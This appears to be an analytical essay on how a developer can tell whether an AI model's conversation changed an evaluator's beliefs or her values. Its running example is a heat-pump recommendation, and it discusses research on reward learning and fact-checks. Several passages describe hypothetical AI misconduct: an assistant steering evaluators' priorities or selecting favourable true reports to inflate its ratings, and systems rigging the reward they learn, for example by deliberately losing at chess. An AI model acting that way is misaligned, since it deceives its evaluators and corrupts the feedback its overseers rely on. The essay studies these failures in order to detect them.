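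As a precaution, the developer can ask about the same belief in two forms, such as a percentage and a number of nights out of 30. He can also ask about a fact she will certainly have learned, like the length of the warranty. If her answer to that question doesn't change, her other unchanged answers are little evidence that her beliefs stayed the same. A small cash prize for predicting the pump's measured noise level would give her a reason to report small changes. Bets can mislead when money is worth more to a person in some outcomes than in others, as in Tsakas's insurance example, but a few pounds are probably worth the same to her whether or not the pump hums.

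### Asking about cases where the facts are given

The most direct way to measure her weights is to take her beliefs out of the question. A stipulated-fact question asks her to rate a described case whose relevant facts are given. For example: "Suppose this pump will certainly save you money and will certainly be noisy. How would you rate the recommendation?" The probabilities are now 1 and 0, so before the conversation her answer should be:

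5 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 5

After the conversation, the low-noise story still predicts 5, because the question stipulates a noisy pump, so learning about the real one makes no difference. The heating-bills story predicts 7.5, because her answer is now just the weight she puts on savings. The two stories' predictions for this question therefore differ by 2.5 points.

The developer should also ask the opposite question, about a pump that is certain to be quiet and to save nothing. With both answers, the developer can distinguish more explanations for the new rating than with either alone. Each change in the table below would raise her rating of the real pump from 5 to 6.5.

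| What changed | Saves money, noisy | Quiet, saves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of quiet rises to 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weights move to 7.5 for savings and 2.5 for quiet | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Weights move to 6 and 4, and probability of quiet rises to 0.425 | 6 | 4 |
| Carbon emissions start to count, worth 1.5 points | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The last row assumes she thinks both imaginary pumps would cut her emissions. Both answers could also rise because she is using the scale more generously, but then her ratings of the recipe and the travel plan should rise too.

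The developer can also use her answers to check the whole account. The stipulated-fact questions give her weights and the belief questions give her probabilities, so the developer can multiply and add them to predict her rating of the real pump. If the prediction is 6.5, the account is at least consistent. If it is 5.5, the account is missing something, such as a feature nobody asked about or a change in belief that she didn't report.

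Stipulated-fact questions probably fail most often when people fill in missing details. "Noisy" might have meant a roar to her before the conversation and a low hum afterwards. Her answer would then rise because she is imagining a quieter pump, even though she cares about noise as much as before. The question should therefore include how loud the pump is and when it runs, ideally with a recording.

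She may also hold further beliefs about what the stipulated facts lead to. In the earlier example, where she wanted quiet for sleep and savings for the mortgage, her answer about the noisy pump would rise to 7.5 even though she had only updated two beliefs. The developer can deal with this by stipulating facts at the same level he chose for her values. He could describe a pump that keeps her awake but whose savings determine whether she can pay the mortgage. If her answer stays the same, she probably cares as much about sleep and the mortgage as she did before.

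The evaluator may also refuse the stipulation. If she has just read that the pump has a low-noise mode, she may find it hard to rate it as if it were certainly noisy, and may allow for some chance that it isn't without saying so. It is better to describe an unnamed pump. The case should also be ordinary enough for her to imagine living with it, since people are often poor judges of how they would react to things they have never experienced.

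The formula itself may be wrong for her. If quiet only matters to her in a pump worth buying, she might give a 1 to a quiet pump that saves nothing, and that rating would be poor evidence of how much quiet adds to a pump that does save money. Asking her to rate a third pump that is quiet and saves money would help reveal this. If the formula is right, the third rating should be the sum of the other two. If it is much higher, the features do not simply add up.

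Finally, the questions can influence what they measure. Asking an evaluator about noise beforehand may make her pay more attention to it during the conversation, and she may remember her first answers and repeat them to seem consistent. With enough evaluators, the developer can ask half of them these questions only afterwards. If their answers match the later answers of the people who were asked twice, the early questions probably had little effect.

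### Giving some people only the facts

The questions so far can show what changed in an evaluator, but not which part of the conversation changed it. To find that out, the developer needs more evaluators, whom he can randomly assign to three groups. One group talks with the assistant, a second reads a plain list of the factual claims the assistant made, and a third does something unrelated for the same length of time. Everyone rates the saved recommendation before and after.

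Suppose all three groups start with an average rating of 5. The group that read the list of facts rises to 6.2, and the group that talked with the assistant rises to 6.5. The third group, included because ratings can drift even when nothing relevant has happened, stays at 5. Reading the facts then accounts for about 1.2 points, and the rest of the conversation adds 0.3, which could come from the repetition, the friendly tone or the assistant's replies to particular worries.

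The 1.2 points may include some value change, because a list of facts about heating bills can make people think about money and so change the weight they give it. The 0.3 may include some belief updating, because a conversation can explain a fact that people misunderstand when they read it in a list. The developer should therefore ask all three groups the belief and stipulated-fact questions. Agreement between the first two groups does not show that the evidence was fair, because a list taken from a one-sided conversation is one-sided too.

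With a single evaluator, the developer can try withdrawing a fact. Suppose the low-noise mode turns out to work only in mild weather, when she would hardly need the heating. He tells her and asks for a third rating. If the low-noise story is right and she believes the correction, her probability of quiet should fall back towards 0.2 and her rating towards 5. If the heating-bills story is right, the mode never affected her rating, so it should stay at 6.5.

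A rating that returns to its earlier level is fairly good evidence that the evaluator's beliefs had changed rather than their values. A rating that doesn't return is harder to interpret, because people often accept a correction without changing their overall judgement. For *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign to test whether fact-checks of a politician change people's opinion of him as well as their beliefs.

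In the first, participants read a news article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime, and some versions added FBI figures showing a long decline. A control group read about birdwatching. In one of the two samples, Trump supporters who saw his claims without the figures averaged 4.17 on a five-point scale of how much crime had risen, while those who also saw the figures averaged 3.31. Yet Nyhan and colleagues found no significant change in how favourably his supporters viewed him. There is some room for doubt in the larger sample, where supporters' ratings of Trump fell by an estimated 0.21 points, with a standard error of 0.13.

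The second experiment took place straight after a presidential debate and corrected a claim about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. Trump supporters again moved towards the facts. Five days later, those who had seen the correction were a little less likely to say Trump had won the debate, but they rated him about as highly as other supporters did and were just as likely to intend to vote for him.

Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, found the same pattern with far more people. Their eight experiments during the 2020 campaign had 17,681 participants and covered 21 pieces of misinformation. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a week later. They changed attitudes towards the people and groups concerned by less than half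 a point out of 100.

The weights may explain why a rating stays put after a correction. How far a rating moves depends on the change in belief multiplied by the weight on that belief, and a voter's opinion of a presidential candidate rests on many things besides one crime statistic. If the weight on that statistic is close to zero, even a large correction will hardly move the rating. So the developer can't conclude from an unchanged rating that the person's values changed during the original conversation.

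The heat pump is an easier case because the evaluator has few reasons for her rating and the developer has already measured the weight of each. If her weight on quiet is still 5, a fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.2 should lower her rating by 1.5 points. If she reports the lower probability but still says 6.5, she may be sticking to her second rating out of habit or pride. To check, the developer could show both the original claim and the correction to someone who never gave a second rating, and see what rating that person gives.

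People can also accept a correction while resenting it. In the first experiment, Trump supporters who read the fact-check rated the article less accurate and less fair, even though their beliefs about crime had moved towards the correction. An evaluator who feels the developer is trying to talk her out of her opinion may react the same way, so the correction should come from a neutral source and give no hint of which rating the developer prefers.

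### Dividing the change between beliefs and values

With data from many evaluators, researchers often use mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among the routes that produce it. Here the conversation is the cause, the rating is the outcome, and belief is the mediator, the step between them. The analyst estimates how much the conversation changes beliefs and how much a difference in belief changes the rating among people who had the same kind of conversation. Multiplying these two estimates gives the indirect effect, which runs through beliefs. The rest of the conversation's effect on the rating is the direct effect.

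For example, suppose the conversation raises the average probability of quiet by 0.3, and each extra 0.1 of probability goes with another half point on the rating. The indirect effect is then 1.5 points. If ratings rose by 1.5 points in total, the change in beliefs accounts for all of it.

Random assignment makes the first estimate trustworthy because only chance determined who talked with the assistant. It doesn't do the same for the second, because people's beliefs weren't randomly assigned. Someone who loves new gadgets may expect the pump to be quiet and also rate any new gadget highly. The analyst would then attribute to her belief an effect that comes from her enthusiasm. Mediation analysis therefore requires assuming that belief and rating have no common causes other than those the analyst has measured and adjusted for.

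It also has to assume that the conversation did not create a common cause, which is a strong assumption when the conversation is with an AI assistant. If half an hour of good answers makes people trust the assistant more, that trust may lead them both to believe its claim about noise and to rate its recommendation higher because the assistant made it. Measuring trust does not fully solve the problem, because the conversation itself changes trust.

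Random errors in the belief reports usually weaken the measured link between belief and rating, which makes the indirect effect too small and the direct effect too large. Since so many belief reports do not change at all, a careless analyst could easily find a large direct effect and conclude that the assistant had changed people's values. Even a correctly measured direct effect includes everything that did not operate through the beliefs in the analysis, which may mean changes in weights, beliefs that nobody asked about, a looser use of the scale, and gratitude.

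Perfect measurements would still leave one difficulty, which arises when beliefs and weights change together. Suppose the evaluator learns about the low-noise mode, so that her probability of quiet rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the same conversation moves her weights to 7.5 for savings and 2.5 for quiet. Her new rating is:

7.5 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 6 + 1.25 = 7.25

It has risen by 2.25 points. If only her beliefs had changed, it would have gone from 5 to 6.5, a rise of 1.5. If only her weights had changed, it would also have gone from 5 to 6.5. But 1.5 and 1.5 make 3, which is 0.75 too much. The difference is the interaction between the two changes:

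(2.5 − 5) × (0.5 − 0.2) = −2.5 × 0.3 = −0.75

She learned that the pump was quieter just as she came to care less about quiet, so the news mattered less to her than it would have before. The change in her rating consists of +1.5 from beliefs, +1.5 from values and −0.75 from the interaction between them.

The data don't determine how to divide the −0.75 interaction between beliefs and weights. If we change her beliefs first, they add 1.5 points and her weights then add 0.75, so beliefs explain two-thirds of the rise. If we change her weights first, beliefs explain one-third. Splitting the interaction evenly is also a convention, and it gives 1.125 points each. An analyst who reports only a percentage has chosen one of these conventions without saying so.

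The developer can avoid the problem by asking what rating the evaluator would have given if she had learned the same facts but her weights had stayed the same. The answer is 6.5, and it does not depend on any convention. A developer who wants to keep what the evaluator learned but is doubtful about how her values changed can use that number directly, without knowing what share of the 2.25 points was learning.

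### Learning goals and beliefs from the same choices

The methods above add questions to an ordinary rating. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) instead builds the distinction between beliefs and values into the way an AI system learns from people. It considers a person who watches two short stretches of a robot's behaviour and says which she prefers. Each stretch is a partial trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions that stops partway through.

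To learn from her choices, the system needs a theory of how she makes them. The usual theory is that she adds up the rewards she sees in each stretch of the robot's behaviour and prefers the one with the higher total, called the partial return. But people also care about where a stretch leaves the robot. A chess player who sees one side capture a queen favours that side because she expects it to win. If the system ignores her expectations, it may conclude that she values capturing queens for its own sake, mistaking an instrumental preference for a fundamental one.

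Marklund and Van Roy propose that she scores each stretch by its bootstrapped return:

score = the rewards at each step + V(the final situation)

V is her estimate of the reward still to come, so it depends on what she believes, even though engineers call it a value function. The rewards represent her goals.

In the opening example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the grid is a row of six squares, with the robot on the second and the treasure on the sixth. Each step subtracts 1 point, and reaching the treasure adds 10. In stretch A the robot takes one step left to the end of the row, and in stretch B it takes two steps right.

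Someone who thinks the left end is a dead end expects five more steps after A, so A scores −1 + 5 = 4. She expects two more steps after B, so B scores −2 + 8 = 6, and she chooses B. A second person wants the same thing but thinks the row wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She expects only one more step after A, so A scores −1 + 9 = 8 while B still scores 6, and she chooses A.

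The partial return cannot account for this, because it scores A at −1 and B at −2 whatever the person believes. An alternative theory, cumulative advantage, scores each step by how far it falls short of the best one available. This lets beliefs affect choices, but the learning system has to treat those beliefs as correct. If the system's model correctly has a row that does not wrap round, and the person is assumed to know this too, her choice of A looks like evidence that she wants the robot at the left end. With the bootstrapped return, the system can instead infer that she wants the treasure and expects good things to follow from the left end.

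The system can separate rewards from the forecast because rewards count at every step of a stretch, while the forecast counts only for the final situation. Over many comparisons with different steps and endings, the two produce different patterns in the evaluator's choices. Marklund and Van Roy prove a theorem to this effect from two axioms.

Under the first axiom, some reward function represents her preferences between complete futures, including gambles over them. Under the second, she has some belief about how events will continue, and she prefers one partial trajectory to another exactly when she prefers the complete future she believes it leads to. Her belief can be wrong, but it must imply that the starting point doesn't affect how often each situation occurs in the long run, so a short stretch of behaviour has only temporary effects.

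Given these axioms, the theorem guarantees that some combination of rewards and forecast reproduces all the person's choices between stretches. In any such combination, the rewards correctly represent her preferences between complete futures. Her mistaken beliefs appear in the forecast and in a constant subtracted from the reward at every step. That constant is the average reward she expects in the long run, and because it is the same everywhere, it does not affect how futures rank.

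This is consistent with the earlier results about how little choices reveal, because the axioms supply the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said any such inference needs. The axioms assume that the person's choices serve her goals as she sees them, which rules out someone who always chooses against her own wishes. They also assume that her goals concern things she can see in the trajectory, and that any mistaken beliefs are about what happens next.

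Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who both wanted the robot in the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The system recovered the same goal from each person's choices, but it needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people chose according to the bootstrapped return, with some randomness, so the experiment shows that the method works if people choose that way, but it doesn't test whether real people do.

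The method still works under one wrong assumption about how people judge. If they judge only the rewards they see, the system can learn a forecast of zero everywhere and still infer their goals correctly. But if they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs about how the world works, the bootstrapped model fails, as do the other two models.

In principle, a developer could use this to study a change in an evaluator by collecting her choices before and after she talks with the assistant and fitting the model to each set separately. A change in the forecast would be a belief update, and a change in the rewards would be a value change. The two stretches she compares could be short accounts of a winter with a heat pump, describing the bills and the noise week by week. A written recommendation alone would not be enough, because it contains no outcomes, so her opinion of it is nearly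 all forecast.

No evaluator will make two sets of 15,000 choices in a day. Marklund and Van Roy found that learning goes faster when the two stretches being compared end in the same situation, because the evaluator's forecasts of what comes next are then equal and cancel out. In the heat pump example, she could compare two accounts of the same winter that both end in spring with the pump removed and the house as it was before. In one she had low bills and a noisy bedroom, and in the other high bills and silence. Whatever she believes about heat pumps in general, she has little left to forecast, so her choice depends mostly on how much she minds the noise.

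## Checking whether the change could be predicted or steered

If the developer could have predicted before the conversation that the evaluator's rating would go up, that would be a reason to doubt that she had only learned something about the pump. Someone who learns from evidence can expect her beliefs to change, but not to rise or fall on average. The developer can check this without knowing whether the pump is quiet.

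### Why learning has no expected direction

The evaluator initially thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the pump is quiet. Suppose she is about to read two randomly drawn owner reports instead of talking with the assistant. An owner reports that the pump is quiet with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.4 if it isn't, because some people don't notice a hum.

If the pump is quiet, both reports will say so with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is noisy, both will still say it is quiet with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Her chance of reading two favourable reports is therefore:

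0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128 + 0.128 = 0.256

Half of that comes from the case where the pump is quiet, so two favourable reports should raise her probability to 0.5. The same calculation gives the other rows below. The ratings assume that both her weights stay at 5 and her probability of savings stays at 0.8.

| What the two reports say | Chance of this | Her probability of quiet | Her rating |
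|---|---|---|---|
| Both quiet | 0.256 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| One quiet, one noisy | 0.448 | 0.143 | 4.71 |
| Both noisy | 0.296 | 0.027 | 4.14 |

Multiply each probability of quiet by the chance that she ends up with it, and the average is where she started:

0.128 + 0.064 + 0.008 = 0.2

Her expected later rating is therefore still 5. Other numbers would give the same result. By Bayes' rule, the chance of seeing some evidence times the probability of quiet given that evidence is the chance that she sees the evidence and the pump is quiet. Summing this over everything she might see gives her original probability of quiet. This is the martingale property, which means that the expected future value of a quantity, given present information, equals its present value. The intuition, which Brown and Chan (2025) give in *How Much Can I Make?*, is that a person who expects to change her belief in some direction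 should have changed it already.

The average stays the same even though her rating will probably fall. There is about a 74% chance that it drops, by 0.29 or 0.86 points, but the possible rise is larger, at 1.5 points. So the developer has to compare average ratings, because counting how many people went up or down would be misleading.

The table also shows that honest learning produces a 6.5 about one time in four, so we can't tell from her rating alone whether anyone pushed her. The calculation is valid only if the reports were drawn at random rather than chosen by the assistant.

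### Asking the evaluator to forecast her own rating

The developer can turn this into a test by asking the evaluator, before the conversation, what rating she expects to give afterwards. He needs the average of her possible later ratings, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is (5 in the example), not her single most likely rating (4.71). He can get this average by, for example, having her spread 100 points over the possible ratings to show how likely each one is.

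First, her forecast should match her current rating. If she says 5 now and forecasts 6, she may have evidence that she hasn't used yet, or she may expect to change in some way other than by learning. Expecting that kind of change isn't irrational, because the martingale property applies to her beliefs and need not hold for her weights. Someone expecting a baby, for example, may know that she will soon care much more about a quiet house.

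Her later rating should then match her forecast on average over many cases. In the example, honest learning alone gives the later rating a standard deviation of about 0.91 points, so it is not unusual for one evaluator's rating to end up 1.5 points above her forecast. With 100 independent cases, the standard error of the average is about 0.09 points, so an average of 0.5 points above forecast would be very hard to attribute to chance.

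The developer needs to compare an evaluator's forecast with both her first rating and her final one. An evaluator who knows that the assistant always persuades her might forecast a final rating of 6 and then give a 6. Her forecast was correct, and only the gap between it and her first rating shows that she expected to change her rating.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose 100 people all rate the same pump, each after reading her own two random reports, and the pump is in fact quiet. Their average rating will rise to about 5.83 through learning alone, because they all started out doubting something true. The martingale property holds on average across quiet and noisy pumps, so the developer needs many different pumps or, better still, many different subjects. He should also correct for drift in how people use the scale, as with any repeated rating.

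The forecast doesn't have to come from the evaluator. Anything the developer knew beforehand can serve, such as her first rating, the subject, or which version of the assistant she was going to talk to. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built a test of this kind for language models. They fitted a straight line to changes in belief:

change in belief = a + M × first belief

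For a Bayesian, M should be zero, because her first belief does not predict which way she will move on average. A positive M means that higher first beliefs tend to rise more, so a model that starts out leaning one way tends to move further in that direction as it reasons.

As each model reasoned, a separate language model rated how strongly its writing supported a claim, from 0 to 1. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts of real events and 0.103 for posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. On the forecasting questions, predictions tended to be less accurate when M was further from zero.

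The forum result is harder to interpret because many of the posts concern values. A score for how strongly a model supports a moral claim mixes what the model treats as true with what it treats as important, and only judgments about what is true have to satisfy the martingale property. If this regression is used on people's ratings, random error is also likely to push M below zero, because a person whose first rating was accidentally too high will tend to give a lower one later, whatever happens in between.

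### Comparing how far beliefs move with how sure they become

A person's beliefs can swing widely without rising or falling on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. If evidence moves a Bayesian's beliefs a lot, it should on average also make her much more certain.

Call her probability at time t pₜ. The test uses two quantities:

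movement = the sum of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² over all the steps

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

Uncertainty, p(1 − p), is highest at a probability of 0.5, where it is 0.25, and is zero when she is certain either way. For a Bayesian whose prior is correct, whatever kind of evidence she receives:

expected movement = expected uncertainty reduction

The two owners' reports satisfy this. Her expected squared change in belief is 0.033, and her uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.16 to an average of 0.127.

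Now suppose an evaluator's probability of quiet goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.5. Her movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, but she is exactly as unsure as when she started, so her uncertainty reduction is zero. That is 0.18 of excess movement. It doesn't make her irrational, because a Bayesian might have gone through the same sequence after one good report and one bad one. But she should not do it too often. If the only alternative to falling back from 0.8 to 0.5 is becoming certain, she should fall back 40% of the time and become certain 60% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Becoming certain from 0.8 gives a movement of 0.04 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.16, which is a shortfall of 0.12. Over many cases the two cancel:

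0.4 × 0.18 − 0.6 × 0.12 = 0

One person's beliefs have to swing wildly before they are strong evidence on their own. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. The evaluator would have to go from 0.5 to 0.8 and back twelve times to exceed that. With data from many people, the developer can instead average movement minus uncertainty reduction over all the belief changes and test whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The ratio of average movement to average uncertainty reduction, which should be about 1 for Bayesians, shows how large the problem is.

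The developer should run this test on the evaluator's probabilities, not her ratings, because a probability by itself shows how uncertain she is. If she gives the pump a rating of 5, she may be sure that it is mediocre, or she may think it is equally likely to be excellent or terrible. A Bayesian in the second position should expect to revise her rating much more. To test ratings directly, the developer would have to ask her how spread out she thinks the possibilities are.

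People tend to fail this test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. Random reporting errors also create excess movement, but they would have had to be implausibly large to account for all of it. Some people seemed consistently prone to excess movement, since those with a lot of it in the first half of a year tended to have a lot in the second half too.

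Brown and Chan found a much larger gap in a survey of Americans' wage expectations. The survey asked people how likely it was that their best job offer in the next four months would fall into each of six wage ranges, and asked again four months later. Among 2,456 people, average movement was 0.936 and average uncertainty reduction was 0.181, a ratio of 5.18. In 22% to 37% of the comparisons, depending on the threshold for "likely", someone first gave a wage range no chance and later considered it likely.

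That ratio probably overstates how badly people learn. The wage ranges differed between surveys, so Brown and Chan had to estimate the later probabilities by fitting a curve. Most of the respondents were employed and not looking for work, and may not have thought very hard about the question. Misreporting alone is an unlikely explanation, because in their simulations it would have required errors totalling 116 percentage points across each person's six first answers.

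The test also has an important blind spot. The excess movement in a single step is (2p − 1) × (p − the new belief), which is zero whenever p is 0.5, so the test would miss an assistant that moved every undecided evaluator from 0.5 to 0.8. Checking whether the average belief has changed would catch this, but that check can miss errors that the test detects. In simulations of 100 people who modestly overreacted to evidence, Augenblick and Rabin's test detected the problem 62% of the time and the check on the average only 3% of the time, so it makes sense to run both.

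### When the learner can steer what it learns

An assistant can influence what an evaluator says at the end of their conversation. If it is also supposed to learn from her what to aim for, it can end up choosing its own aim. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse systems like this, which learn a reward function while already acting to maximise it. They define two properties that such a learning process should have.

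A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle which reward function is right, so that the system's actions can only affect how much it finds out. Formally, let R be a reward function, h the history of what the system has done and observed, and μ a way the world might be. Then there must be some fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that:

P(R | h) = the sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

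The history enters only through P(μ | h), which is what the system has learned about the world.

A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function, averaged over those the system might end up with, is the same whatever the system plans to do. The expected reward function then has the martingale property. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

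Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child will ask one parent and adopt the answer as the goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so it brings a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, while becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1 if medicine is the goal. The kind of learning involved depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

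| What the child believes | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
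| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When the parents agree, there is a fact about what they both think, and asking either one reveals it. When the mother is sure to say banker and the father doctor, the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask. The problem is less obvious when the parents' answers are independent. The child can't make either career more likely, but in some possible worlds the mother would say banker and the father doctor, and in those worlds the right answer depends only on which parent the child happens to ask.

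A riggable process can make a system do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be the goal. A child who knows what both parents will say still asks her, because her answer leads to 10 − 1 = 9 points and the father's leads to only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system that maximises its expected reward never accepts a guaranteed loss of this sort when the process is unriggable.

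Being unriggable is still not enough, as their chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that side. Before the toss, it can choose to swap its goals, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, its goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the system will swap the goals and lose deliberately.

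Something similar could happen with ratings. Suppose an assistant recommends a quiet, expensive pump to a random half of the evaluators and a noisy, cheap one to the rest. It then talks each group into caring more about their pump's good feature, so that their weight on that feature rises from 5 to 7.5 and their weight on the other falls from 5 to 2.5. Across all evaluators, the average weights on quiet and savings are both still 5, so a check on average weights would miss the change. But if each pump is certain to have its one good feature and to lack the other, everyone's rating rises from 5 to 7.5. The developer would see the steering if he looked at the ratings, or at the weights separately for each pump.

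Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, if we can invent enough possible worlds and reward functions. For the child with independent parents, this means supposing that when both would say banker, the right goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The expected results then match, but nobody would think the parents meant this. Showing that a process is unriggable therefore doesn't show that there was ever a sensible fact for the system to discover.

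### Asking what she would have said otherwise

Their remedy is to have the system aim for what it would have learned if it had behaved in some fixed, harmless way. They give the example of a reward function kept in an envelope. If we tell the system to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own, but if we tell it to maximise the one that would have been there if we had never switched it on, it gains nothing by changing what's in the envelope.

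To apply this to any learning process, we choose a default way of behaving, called π, and work out for each possible world what the system would have learned by following it:

P(R | μ) = the sum over all h of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

These probabilities depend only on the world and the chosen default, so the new process is uninfluenceable by definition.

Armstrong and colleagues tried this in a small simulated grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a parent on either side. The default was to walk to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would say. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the ordinary system avoided asking either of them. Without an answer, it could treat banking as half right, so it went to the money. By its own measure it scored 4.9 points, but its true score was −0.1. The counterfactual system went to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.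 When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary system asked the father because he was closer. Its expected score was 5.2, but its true average was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual system.

The counterfactual system scored better partly because the experiment measured both systems against the answer that the default would have produced. The scores show how badly a system can go wrong when it controls what it learns from, but not that the mother was the right person to ask. Someone still has to choose the default, and that choice determines whose opinion counts.

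For the heat pump, the default could be that the evaluator reads reports from two randomly chosen owners and the assistant says nothing to her. The developer would then want to know what rating she would have given under that default. He can't observe this rating once she has talked with the assistant, but he can estimate it by randomly assigning other evaluators to read the reports instead. Whether to use the estimate in a training objective is a separate decision.

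*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out limits of this approach. The system can learn to estimate the counterfactual only if people would respond the same way in the imagined situation as in the real one. The system may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default. If the assistant tells the evaluator about a low-noise mode that no owner has mentioned, her better-informed rating will not count. Even an uninfluenceable system may seek more information than people want to give it. The paper's example is a system that forcefully interrogates someone about her preferences.

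Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a more basic difficulty for anyone training an assistant on ratings, because developers usually want to be able to change their minds about what counts as good feedback, and they may be unable to change a process that is safe from the assistant's influence.

### What passes the tests, and what fails them innocently

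A change in values can pass the tests if nobody can predict its direction. Suppose the conversation is equally likely to move the evaluator's weights to 7.5 for savings and 2.5 for quiet, or the other way round. Her rating becomes 6.5 in one case and 3.5 in the other, so the average is 5, as she forecast, even though she has learned nothing about the pump. Answers to stipulated-fact questions would show the change in each person's weights, but the average rating would not.

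Evaluators who never change their reported beliefs also pass, because their movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. People's reports often don't change, as in *The Belief Update Gate*, so a good result may only mean that few people moved the slider.

Evaluators who are learning sincerely can still fail this check. Suppose an evaluator reads the two random reports but forgets her initial doubt and reasons as if quiet and noisy had been equally likely. Two favourable reports now take her to 0.8, mixed reports to 0.4 and two unfavourable ones to 0.1. Her average later belief is about 0.41, and her average rating rises predictably from 5 to about 6.07, although nobody has misled her and her values are the same. Brown and Chan also found that people changed their wage expectations more after good offers than after bad ones, which would have a similar effect. A developer who finds a predictable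 rise therefore needs to know whether the same people show one when they learn from a source that has no interest in the result.

Careful learners can also fail these tests if many of them start with the same mistaken belief. Brown and Chan give the example of a perfect Bayesian who thinks something has a 70% chance of being true when the real chance is 50%, and who then learns the answer. Over many repetitions, her belief falls by an average of 20 percentage points, and her movement averages 0.29 while her uncertainty reduction is 0.21, so she fails both tests. They acknowledge that their survey can't distinguish people who learn badly from people who started out wrong.

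In the heat pump case, suppose evaluators generally think that 20% of pumps run quietly, perhaps because they remember older models, but half of them now do. After two random reports on each of many pumps, their average belief will rise to about 0.26 and their average rating to about 5.31. If they could listen to the pumps, their average belief would rise to 0.5 and their average rating to 6.5. From the ratings alone, the developer can't distinguish this from the effect of an assistant pushing its own recommendations. The developer can check by measuring the noise of a sample of the pumps. If half are quiet, honest learning could produce an average belief anywhere up to 0.5, but the evaluators' mistaken starting belief can't fully explain an average above that.

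## Checking for true but selective information

An assistant can raise the evaluator's rating without saying anything false or changing what she cares about. Suppose it shows her two genuine reports from owners of the heat pump, both saying that the pump is quiet. If she assumes the reports were drawn at random, her probability of quiet rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and her rating from 5 to 6.5, as before. Her answers to the stipulated-fact questions stay at 5, so the developer correctly concludes that her weights have not changed.

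But the assistant had ten reports and would have shown her two favourable ones whenever there were at least two, so she has learned almost nothing about the pump.

### Two reports out of ten

To see why, we need the chance that the assistant could find two favourable reports among the ten. Each owner still reports a quiet pump with probability 0.8 if it is quiet and 0.4 if it is noisy. The assistant comes up short only if none of the reports is favourable or exactly one is. The chance of that is:

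if the pump is quiet: 0.2¹⁰ + 10 × 0.8 × 0.2⁹ ≈ 0.000004

if the pump is noisy: 0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.006 + 0.040 = 0.046

So she would see two favourable reports almost certainly if the pump is quiet, and with probability 0.954 if it is noisy. By Bayes' rule, her probability of quiet should now be:

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.954) ≈ 0.208

and her rating should be:

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.208 = 4 + 1.04 = 5.04

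A warranted update is one that the evidence supports given how someone selected it. Here it adds 0.04 to her rating, and the other 1.46 points come from mistaking selected reports for random ones. The warranted update is small because the assistant can nearly always find two favourable reports, whether the pump is quiet (typically eight favourable reports out of ten) or noisy (typically four).

The same two reports mean more if the assistant had fewer to choose from:

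| Reports available | Warranted probability of quiet | Warranted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.389 | 5.94 |
| 5 | 0.272 | 5.36 |
| 10 | 0.208 | 5.04 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 5 |

### What she needs to know about the selection

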